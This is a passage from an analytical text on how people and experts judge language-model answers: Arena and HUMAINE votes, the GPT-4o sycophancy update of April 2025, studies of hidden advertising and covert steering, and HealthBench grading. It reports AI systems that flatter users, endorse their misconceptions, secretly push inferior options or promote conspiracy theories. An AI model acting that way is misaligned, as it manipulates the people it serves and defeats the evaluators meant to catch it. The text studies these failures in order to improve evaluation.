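Lee's worked example starts with a pilot of 50 votes in which one model wins 56%. Confirming this margin of 0.06 should take about 731 votes, but Lee gives 500 as a typical upper limit for a pair on Arena. A developer who stopped at 500 votes and found no significant difference should not conclude that the models are equally good. The pilot estimate is also imprecise, since with 50 votes the true win rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%.

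Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in older Arena data, Lee found six (17.6%) with a margin of 0.10 or less. With so few pairs, sampling error alone would allow a true share of 8% to 34%. The median margin of those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Half of the 34 pairs had a margin above 0.32, which takes only about 26 votes to detect.

The top 15 models of November 2026, however, are within 34 rating points of each other. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to 70 points, so every pair of them would be one of Lee's hard cases.

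Ties were more common between closely matched models, as one would expect if voters notice when answers are close. The median tie rate was 11% across well-sampled pairs and 21% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. Lee's main analysis discards ties, which makes differences look easier to detect than they are. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each model, the margins of the closest pairs shrank further.

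Small margins also turned up outside chat. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of votes on AI-generated images, 14.2% of comparisons had a margin of 0.10 or less. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the programs before they vote, 41% of 66 model pairs had margins that small. Running a program shows whether it works, but people also judge its design and the readability of its code, which may be why so many of the margins were small.

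These two percentages are not directly comparable, because each image comparison uses a single prompt while each code comparison averages over many. Both percentages include comparisons with as few as 10 votes. If two models were equal, 10 votes would still produce a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time, so some close pairs must have looked clearer than they were.

The rule assumes independent votes, and close comparisons are sensitive to that assumption. A margin of 0.05 takes about 1,050 independent votes, but if every pair of votes had a correlation of just 0.001, Lee's formula implies that no number would be enough. Lee found negligible correlation among votes on the same prompt, but almost every prompt was used only once, so few votes shared a prompt. The check also could not detect a preference that voters share across all prompts, such as a liking for confident answers.

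### Better prompts and cleverer allocation

Because the required number of votes is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, choosing prompts well can greatly reduce it. Suppose two models differ only on programming, which makes up 20% of prompts, and the better model wins 80% of the votes there. They split the votes evenly on everything else, so the better model wins 56% overall. A developer who samples all kinds of prompts has a margin of 0.06 and needs 731 votes, while one who uses only programming prompts has a margin of 0.30 and needs about 29.

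Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts and structured tasks. With 100 votes per pair, the median pair was 9.3 standard errors from an even split on MT-Bench and 6.1 on Arena. The two sets contained different pairs of models, which could explain part of the gap. The median margin among well-sampled pairs was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321).

Lee compares win rates for pairs of models that appeared in both Arena and MT-Bench. He reports that they varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena, and attributes MT-Bench's advantage to this. Some of that variation is probably an artefact. If a prompt has only one vote, its observed win rate must be 0% or 100%, so randomness in that vote looks like a difference between prompts. The arithmetic of the programming example is a stronger argument for curated prompts than this comparison.

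In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard restricted to expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total, and reported that these prompts separate models more sharply. However, a lead on them may not carry over to everyday use.

Lee describes a scheme that might find the useful prompts automatically. The developer first collects a few votes on every type of prompt, then spends the rest of the budget on the types with the largest differences. This works if the difference between the models is concentrated in a few types. Lee proves that if the difference could be in any type, no scheme does substantially better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. Any uneven scheme risks taking the fewest samples from the type where the models differ.

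Lee tested the scheme by replaying existing votes. On Arena, it did not improve the average chance of detecting a difference, and sometimes reduced the chance, because the first round was too noisy to identify the right prompts. On MT-Bench, the average chance rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, and most of the gain came from a few pairs.

Arena has also tried to reduce the number of votes it needs by choosing which models to compare. Chiang and colleagues simulated a method that favours the matchups expected to reduce uncertainty most. Random matchups took 54% more votes than this method to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a set precision, but only 5% more to estimate their ratings.

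### A few votes can change the top model

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes one would have to remove to put a different model in first place. Testing every subset of votes would take far too long, so they approximated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores. They then deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model, which would be one or two votes in a dataset of 50,000.

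The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to remove. Removing a few at random would almost never have the same effect. Any near-tie is fragile in this way. If one candidate leads by 501 votes to 499, deleting three of the leader's votes reverses the order. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings were more sensitive when the scores were closer. Xing tested Arena votes for loops and found only a tiny misfit, which also suggests that small gaps matter more here than contradictory voting.

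First place on such a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model is better than the one in second. It still brings the developer publicity, and it may also be easy to manipulate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top ranks. They found the MT-Bench rankings much more robust, which they attribute to its expert raters and carefully constructed prompts. Replacing people with AI judges did not consistently make rankings more or less robust.

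### HUMAINE's recruited raters

Arena's voters are whoever visits the site. Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to study participants, built HUMAINE to collect votes from a more representative sample. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, describe recruiting participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns.

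Participants then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. They also named an overall winner. They could call a tie on any question, and did so in 10% of overall verdicts but 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety.

The 65% does not mean that the models were equally safe. People chose their own topics, and many everyday conversations give a model no opportunity to act unsafely. In others, one model may have made a harmful error that the participant missed. The votes do not distinguish these cases, so public votes are a poor way to compare models on safety. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures during real tasks, such as taking unauthorised actions, rather than by votes.

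The answers to separate questions may also be less independent than they seem. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, reports that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the five verdicts. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which people decide which model they prefer and then answer most of the other questions to match.

By then the project had grown to 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes. Demographics explained only about 1% of how individuals judged, but they still affected the rankings. On average, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom. A slight bias in each person's preferences adds up over thousands of votes and easily changes the order of models that are nearly tied.

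### Why prediction stops at 66%

Prolific tried to predict each participant's choice from the conversation. It measured features such as length, structure and flattery, added quality scores from AI judges, and trained models on both. Their accuracy levelled off at about 66%, similar to that of Llama 2's reward models, which had matched 63% to 65% of raters' choices. The models predicted choices easily when one answer had much higher quality scores than the other, and most of their errors came from pairs with similar scores.

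Further attempts to improve the predictions made little difference. An AI judge that read both answers changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when Prolific also supplied the participant's past reasoning. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences did not help. Prolific also showed a model some of the choices, asked it to explain them, and turned the explanations into new features. The conversations were then scored on these features without revealing the winner. The new features made predictions 1.4 points worse, so the explanations had been plausible rationalizations of results the model already knew.

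The remaining 34% has three main possible explanations. It may be noise, meaning that participants would often choose differently if they saw the same conversations again. It may be taste, meaning that different people reliably prefer different things. Or most people may respond to differences between the answers that Prolific's methods failed to extract. Prolific does not claim that the remainder is noise, and plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice.

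That experiment would be a good test of the first reading. Suppose 66% is the best that any predictor could do because the rest is random. If all pairs were equally hard, people would repeat their choice only 55% of the time. If about a third of the pairs were obvious and the others were coin tosses, they would repeat it 66% of the time. Any other mixture falls between these figures, so a repeat rate of 85%, say, would show that much of what Prolific cannot predict is stable. (People might also remember their first answer, which would inflate the rate.)

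A high repeat rate would not show whether the choices reflect taste or a signal the predictor missed. Other people would have to judge the same conversations to separate the two. If they made the same choices as the original participants, the predictor would be missing something that people share, whereas consistently different choices would be better explained by taste. In the published design, each participant votes only on a private conversation, so nobody else has judged it.

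The evidence on taste is mixed so far. Using a rater's history did not improve predictions of which answer they would prefer, which counts against taste, or at least against tastes that show up in past votes. But Prolific found that people have stable habits of judgment. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the separate verdicts favoured the overall winner. In 41%, the choice depended on only some of them, and in 17% at least one favoured the loser. A person who had shown one of the detailed patterns within these groups was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. A rater's history also helped to predict whether they would call a tie, which suggests that people differ more in their criterion for declaring a winner than in which answer they prefer.

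If the predictor missed a signal, some of that signal may not be in the conversation. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe, for example, may choose the answer that uses ingredients they already have. Prolific suspects that close calls often depend on how well an answer fits the person's situation. A predictor given only the transcript would not have this information, even though the choice would be neither random nor a matter of taste.

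The match between the 66% accuracy and the 65% of variation explained by the single factor is probably a coincidence, although Prolific argues that it probably isn't. The two percentages are on different scales, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time but explain none of the variation.

The 66% also depends on which pairs people see. Petrova and colleagues describe matchmaking that deliberately favours pairs of models where the winner is hard to predict. This makes ranking more efficient, but it also means the data contain many close pairs, which lowers the accuracy of any predictor. The 66% is therefore not a general limit on how predictable human preferences are.

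Prolific has a commercial interest in these results. If software cannot predict human choices, companies have to keep paying for human participants, and if demographics explain little, they may want the psychological profiles that Prolific is now collecting. Outsiders cannot try to beat the 66% because Prolific does not release the conversations. But Prolific also recruits by demographic group, so its finding that these groups explain almost nothing about how an individual votes is less convenient for the company.

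### Substance, flattery and near-ties

Prolific also tested whether people vote for better answers or merely for more pleasing ones. AI judges scored how well each answer achieved the user's goal and how much it flattered the user, and Prolific measured each answer's length. For every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, there were 2.49 wins by a more effective answer that did not rely on length or flattery.

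Prolific estimated odds ratios to separate the influence of each feature. An odds ratio of 1.12 means that an advantage of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.12. The last two columns show the odds ratios after Prolific adjusted for which model was stronger overall, and the vote share each implies for an otherwise even pair.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio within models | Implied vote share |
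|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The adjustment removed about 60% of the apparent reward for flattery, because some models that won or lost for other reasons also differed in how much they flattered. The remaining effect is small but well established, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.15. Longer responses were not favored, unlike in several datasets discussed earlier. People also slightly preferred unwarranted confidence to appropriate caution.

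An odds ratio of 1.12 corresponds to about 20 points on Arena's scale, the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026. This comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the two projects have different voters and a model would have to be one standard deviation more flattering on average to gain the full 20 points.

Flattery hardly affects HUMAINE's rankings. When Prolific removed the estimated effects of flattery, length and unwarranted confidence, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99. Flattery is a bigger concern in training, because a reward model fitted to the votes would learn to reward it. If every developer trained on such rewards, all the models could become more flattering together without any change in their rankings. Prolific found no general trend toward more flattery among newer models, although OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering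 update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

A surface feature has more influence on votes when the real differences between answers are smaller. Suppose an answer's advantages in substance and flattery vary independently, each by one standard deviation, and affect votes according to the odds ratios of 1.28 and 1.12. In about 14% of pairs, flattery then outweighs substance, and the less effective answer is more likely to win the vote. If the differences in substance halve while flattery varies as much as before, the share rises to about 24%, even though voters' liking for flattery has not changed.

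In HUMAINE, the share of contests decided by surface features rose from 6.6% toward 9% as more closely matched models joined. Over roughly the same period, the lead of substantive wins over superficial ones narrowed from about 10 percentage points to 6. If both figures count the same contests, the ratio of substantive to superficial wins fell from about 2.5 to about 1.7, and roughly three quarters of contests fell into neither category.

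Prolific attributes the rise to crowding, meaning that more contests are nearly tied on substance and so can be decided by something else. That fits the arithmetic, but the measurement may also have contributed, because AI judges decide which answer was more effective and they too may find strong answers harder to tell apart. If a judge wrongly marks the better of two excellent answers as less effective, and that answer happens to be the more flattering one, a sensible vote for it counts as a superficial win. Experts with time to verify the answers could check a sample of recent contests to show how much of the rise is real.

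## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harmful change that user tests favoured

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sample of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it, so their preferences helped a worse model pass OpenAI's checks.

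The public record consists mainly of two accounts by OpenAI. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. One commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called that explanation "paper thin". Most of what outsiders know comes from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

### Training, testing and release

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

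A small shift in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.05. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training pushes the model toward flattery. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real ones.)

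Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and usage. These users seemed to like the update. None of the tests OpenAI required for a release specifically measured sycophancy.

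The company's expert testers also talked to the model. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because the signals from users were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

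### Sensitivity, standard and sampling

The users in the A/B tests may have been unable to recognise the flattery. If so, this was a failure of sensitivity, and the remedy would be to help raters see the difference, for example by training them or showing them a candid answer alongside the flattering one.

The raters may instead have recognised the flattery and liked it, which would be a failure of standard. A rater's standard is the set of qualities that the rater thinks make an answer better, and it is separate from the criterion for reporting a fault. Helping raters to notice flattery would not correct a standard that rewards it, and might strengthen their preference for it. The developer would need to ask raters a different question, such as which answer is more accurate, or give their votes less weight.

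Or the tests may have included too few of the conversations in which the flattery did harm. This would be a sampling failure, which could be fixed by testing more conversations, longer ones, or ones chosen to expose the fault.

OpenAI's disclosures rule out the simplest version of the sensitivity explanation, in which flattering and candid answers look the same to everyone. Some testers sensed a change, although they did not identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI also believes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favour agreeable answers, which could not happen if agreeableness had no effect on the users giving the ratings. But users can prefer an answer for its agreeableness without realising it. OpenAI itself had expected a fairly subtle update and did not announce it in advance, but later described the model as noticeably more sycophantic.

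The public complaints show that some people recognised the flattery, but not that most did. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only one in 1,000 had noticed, that would have been half a million people.

The favourable A/B tests are consistent with a failure of standard, and HUMAINE voters also slightly favoured flattery. However, the update combined several changes, so users may have liked its fresher information or better use of memory despite the flattery. OpenAI has not published how strongly users preferred the new model or in which kinds of conversation.

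There is also good evidence for a sampling failure. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that an idea is brilliant, and discount the praise only after getting it for ten ideas in a row. OpenAI also said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Brief tests on ordinary tasks would miss much of this. Running more of the same tests might not have helped, though, because none of them scored sycophancy.

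The record therefore does not show how much each failure contributed. If users still chose the flattering answers after OpenAI pointed out the flattery, the cause would be the standard they judged by. If their ratings fell over weeks of use, that would instead suggest that the original test was too short.

### A fault in 2% of conversations

Suppose that an updated model encourages a reckless decision in 2% of conversations. A rater who compares five pairs of conversations, each including one from the updated model, has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of seeing the fault. The rater would need 35 pairs for an even chance and 149 for a 95% chance. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week with the model, the fault occurs 10 million times a week.

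A bigger A/B test may not reveal the problem either. Suppose that the fault appears in 2% of conversations, that everyone who meets it votes against the update, and that the two versions are otherwise equally good. The update wins 49% of votes, and by Lee's rule the developer needs about 26,000 votes to detect the difference. But if users slightly prefer the update's warmer tone and choose it 52% of the time in the other 98% of conversations, it wins 51% of all votes. More votes would then only make the developer more confident that users prefer the harmful version.

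Looking for the fault directly requires much less testing. A tester who always recognises it has a 95% chance of finding at least one example in 149 of the updated model's conversations. A tester who recognises it only half the time needs about 300, and people tend to miss rare targets. This works only if testers know what to look for, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

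### Do people notice flattery?

Experiments since then suggest that people often fail to recognise sycophancy in a short conversation. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 machine-learning novices to debug two programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. Participants did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot but did not rate it significantly lower for helpfulness or reliability.

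When the researchers asked how the chatbots differed, seven participants described something related to sycophancy, five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 had noticed none. Some thought they had received worse help because they had asked worse questions. This mistake is easy to make when every conversation is different, and comparing two answers to the same question would prevent it. Participants did rate the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for improving their work, so they perceived some effects of the difference. They also spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, which may not have been long enough to notice how it tended to respond.

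In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants' written reflections on a sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for a non-sycophantic one. This is only weak evidence that participants could not tell the two AIs apart, because so few of them mentioned objectivity.

Other results point to a failure of standard. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was given no special instructions. In a separate test on factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% correct, the uninstructed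 version with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

Participants were less satisfied with the objective version than with the strongly sycophantic one and rated it lower for respect, at an average of 3.66 out of 5 against 4.47. Their ratings of the uninstructed and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, despite the large gap in accuracy under pressure. However, each person used only one version and may never have seen it give in to pressure on a factual question. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it.

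People can still choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those participants were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Recognising sycophancy need not reduce trust either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants judged AI advisers both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones.

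### Covert slants

An adviser that secretly tries to steer people is a harder test. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one of those also used established influence tactics. These two advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold.

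Most participants still called these advisers helpful. If "not helpful" counts as flagging a fault, d′ gives a rough measure of how well participants distinguished these advisers from the neutral one.

| Decisions | Called neutral adviser helpful | Called the two slanted advisers helpful | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% | 0.0 and 0.4 |

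On financial decisions, people could tell the advisers apart to some extent but had a very high criterion for calling one unhelpful. On emotional decisions, they judged one slanted adviser almost the same as the neutral one. The calculation is only suggestive, because someone could notice a slant and still find the advice useful.

Labels and expertise offer limited protection. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a study of 179 people in which half of those shown clearly labelled advertisements in a chatbot's answers said they had not noticed any advertising language. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent that randomly favoured one of two defensible ways to analyse data. The specialists did not know about this bias and chose the favoured analysis 86% of the time. When they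 justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither choice was an error, but a supervisor reading their justifications would have seen little sign of the agent's influence.

People may even rate misleading answers higher. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Participants found the AI more informative when it promoted the theory. Later corrections reversed the change in their beliefs, so at least some of them could accept the accurate account once they heard it.

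A slant may also have little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. That group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. The researchers' summary of the experiment covers attitudes but not whether participants noticed the slant. They may have missed it, noticed and resisted it, or rarely raised the topic. The small effect is reassuring about persuasion, but it is not evidence that people can detect a slant.

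Warnings make people more suspicious of a model, but not necessarily better at judging its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Telling them that the model was biased against their party made them push back more and cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Because ChatGPT was arguing against misconceptions, the warning also made people more resistant to correction. In signal detection terms, it probably lowered their criterion for rejecting an argument without improving their ability to tell bad arguments from good ones.

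### Changes to OpenAI's release process

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good, and to let volunteers try some models before release. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it used.

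Sycophancy tests address the failure of sampling, provided they include the long, personal conversations in which flattery does the most harm. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the failure of standard, if people come to value candour over time. Acting on testers' impressions means the company will stop a release on weaker evidence. This should catch more harmful updates and delay some harmless ones, but it does not make testers better at recognising flattery.

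Later evidence on whether the changes worked is mixed and indirect. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. An OpenAI model was still markedly sycophantic in 2026, but Naveed and Fain did not test the withdrawn GPT-4o update on the same questions, so the result does not show whether OpenAI's models had improved. Губайловский reports in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers found a tendency to agree with users was one of three weaknesses that had grown worse in language models over the years.

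More favourable reports have weaker evidence. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five informal tests whose results did not match users' complaints that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) cites a University of Cincinnati statement that AI companies have made substantial changes to address the problem. Neither report concerns OpenAI's release process. A stronger test of that process would be a case in which users preferred an update, testers objected and OpenAI held it back.

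## HealthBench: what expert raters can and cannot tell apart

If ordinary users miss faults in AI answers, a developer can hire raters who know the subject. Professional translators judged translations better than crowd workers did, and a physician should notice a wrong dose that most ChatGPT users would miss. One of the largest records of expert judgment on AI answers comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well language models handle health questions.

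### Conversations and criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Its 5,000 conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI simulated these conversations through synthetic generation and adversarial testing by people.

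Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing specific things an answer should include or avoid. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. An answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in all, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether each answer meets them.

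To check the automatic grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions on a sample of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases had judgments from two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35%. The physicians' disagreement rate was therefore only about a third lower than chance, giving a κ of roughly 0.36.

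If all decisions are equally hard and errors are independent, the earlier formula for converting agreement into accuracy gives each physician an accuracy of 87%. A perfect grader would then agree with any one physician 87% of the time, while two physicians would agree with each other only 77.5% of the time.

This helps to explain why GPT-4.1 can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other. Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of 3,000 decisions using macro-F1, an F1 score that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. GPT-4.1 may be less noisy than a single physician. It may also share the physicians' common mistakes, which would raise its score.

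### Where physicians disagree

Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, as a psychometric function would predict. However, Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure both answer quality and disagreement, which weakens the evidence. When they left out each physician's own vote, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

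*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared 82,500 matched decisions from two groups of physicians. Here too, disagreements often concerned plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a medicine.

Physicians also disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases in which medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as for cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). Experts may find it easier to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty than to agree on what a patient meant.

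Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, so making them equally strict would remove little of the disagreement. Physicians also didn't agree more within their apparent specialty, but that test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded.

Most of the variation was specific to particular combinations of physician, answer and criterion. No physician graded the same case twice, so this variation could be random noise or stable differences of opinion. In earlier research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are nearly as inconsistent when they grade text, much of their disagreement is noise that more votes could average out.

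### Physicians as editors

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers to HealthBench conversations. Those who worked without AI scored lowest. Others started from answers by models available in September 2024 and improved them. Physicians who started from answers by the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, reportedly did not improve them.

Published summaries support the earlier part of this result more firmly than the later part. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) confirms that unaided physicians did worse than the most advanced models and that physicians could improve older models' answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without any refinement, which is a weaker claim than saying physicians could not improve those models' answers.

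Even if the gain did vanish, physicians who could not write a better answer might still recognise one. Preference-based training needs only recognition, which is the easier task. An edit raises the score only if the physician notices a weakness and repairs it, and the rubric rewards the repair, so shortening a rambling answer may help the patient but lower the score.

The answers also had plenty of room to improve, since o3 scored 60% and so missed 40% of the points physicians had made available. Physicians as a group had described what was missing, but those who edited the answers apparently did not add it. They may have overlooked the omissions without a list to prompt them, or disagreed with colleagues about what belonged in the answer.

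OpenAI's published scores give the second possibility some support. o3 scored 92.8% on criteria that at least two physicians had validated, so most of its shortfall came from other criteria. GPT-5 thinking later scored 67.2% on the full benchmark, so the answers from April 2025 had scored well below what was achievable under the rubrics.

The low scores of unaided physicians need similarly careful interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that physicians do not normally write chat-style replies. The rubrics also reward thoroughness, with a median of 12 criteria per question in the set that Agnoli and colleagues used. A brief, correct reply that meets four of 12 equally weighted criteria earns only 33%.

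Lack of time is not the whole explanation. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work. Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians who had looked for weaknesses in AI models, so experts could still find faults when that was their task.

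### What rubrics add and what they miss

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with many smaller ones, as error marking does in translation. A grader using one looks for a particular warning, whereas someone reading for a general impression might not notice that it was missing.

Adding up the criteria can still hide a small difference. Suppose one answer meets nine of 12 equally weighted criteria, another meets eight of the same nine, and a grader misjudges each criterion independently 13% of the time. The better answer scores higher about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. If the grader judged only the criterion on which the answers differ, that figure would be 87%. Judging the other 11 criteria adds noise but no information about which answer is better. A developer can reduce this noise by averaging over many conversations, but the average will not reflect a fault that no criterion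 mentions.

Agnoli and colleagues' main study shows how large that gap can be. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. When the rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of overviews made it. The rate of harmful claims not listed in the rubrics is unknown.

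The researchers also checked whether the web pages cited in each overview supported its statements. After correcting for errors in their automatic checker, they estimated that only 56.7% of the cited statements were supported. The share of supported statements in an overview was unrelated to its accuracy as measured by the rubrics. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of its sources advised. A rubric would penalise that advice only if its author had thought to list it.

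### Experts on business decisions

The experts who graded answers for *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had more time for each judgment and still often disagreed. Forty-seven business specialists wrote 413 questions based on cases from their careers. Two specialists independently graded each answer from six AI models without knowing which model had written it. They scored its general qualities, compared it with a checklist of five to ten requirements, and ranked all the answers to the question. Grading one question took about five hours.

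The two specialists' preference rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, this means they put 67% of pairs in the same order. When they ranked by checklist, τ was 0.43, and they agreed on about 72% of pairs. Under the same assumptions as before, these figures imply that each specialist picked the better answer 79% of the time by preference and 83% by checklist. So specialists who spent hours on a question were only slightly above the 75% that defines one just-noticeable difference, and the checklist helped modestly.

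Pooling the specialists' judgments worked much better because most of their disagreements about individual answers cancelled out. About 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking, and the ten harshest specialists ranked the models in nearly the same order as the ten most lenient.

Specialists could also recognise a much better answer when there was one. For 33 questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer, and two other specialists judged it blind alongside six AI answers. They ranked it first 74% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. This does not show that specialists generally outperform the models, because each question's writer had rewritten it, about 30 times on average, until an AI model failed much of the checklist, and the same person wrote both the checklist and the ideal answer. But it does show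 how experts choose when a better answer is in front of them, which the HealthBench editing experiment could not show.

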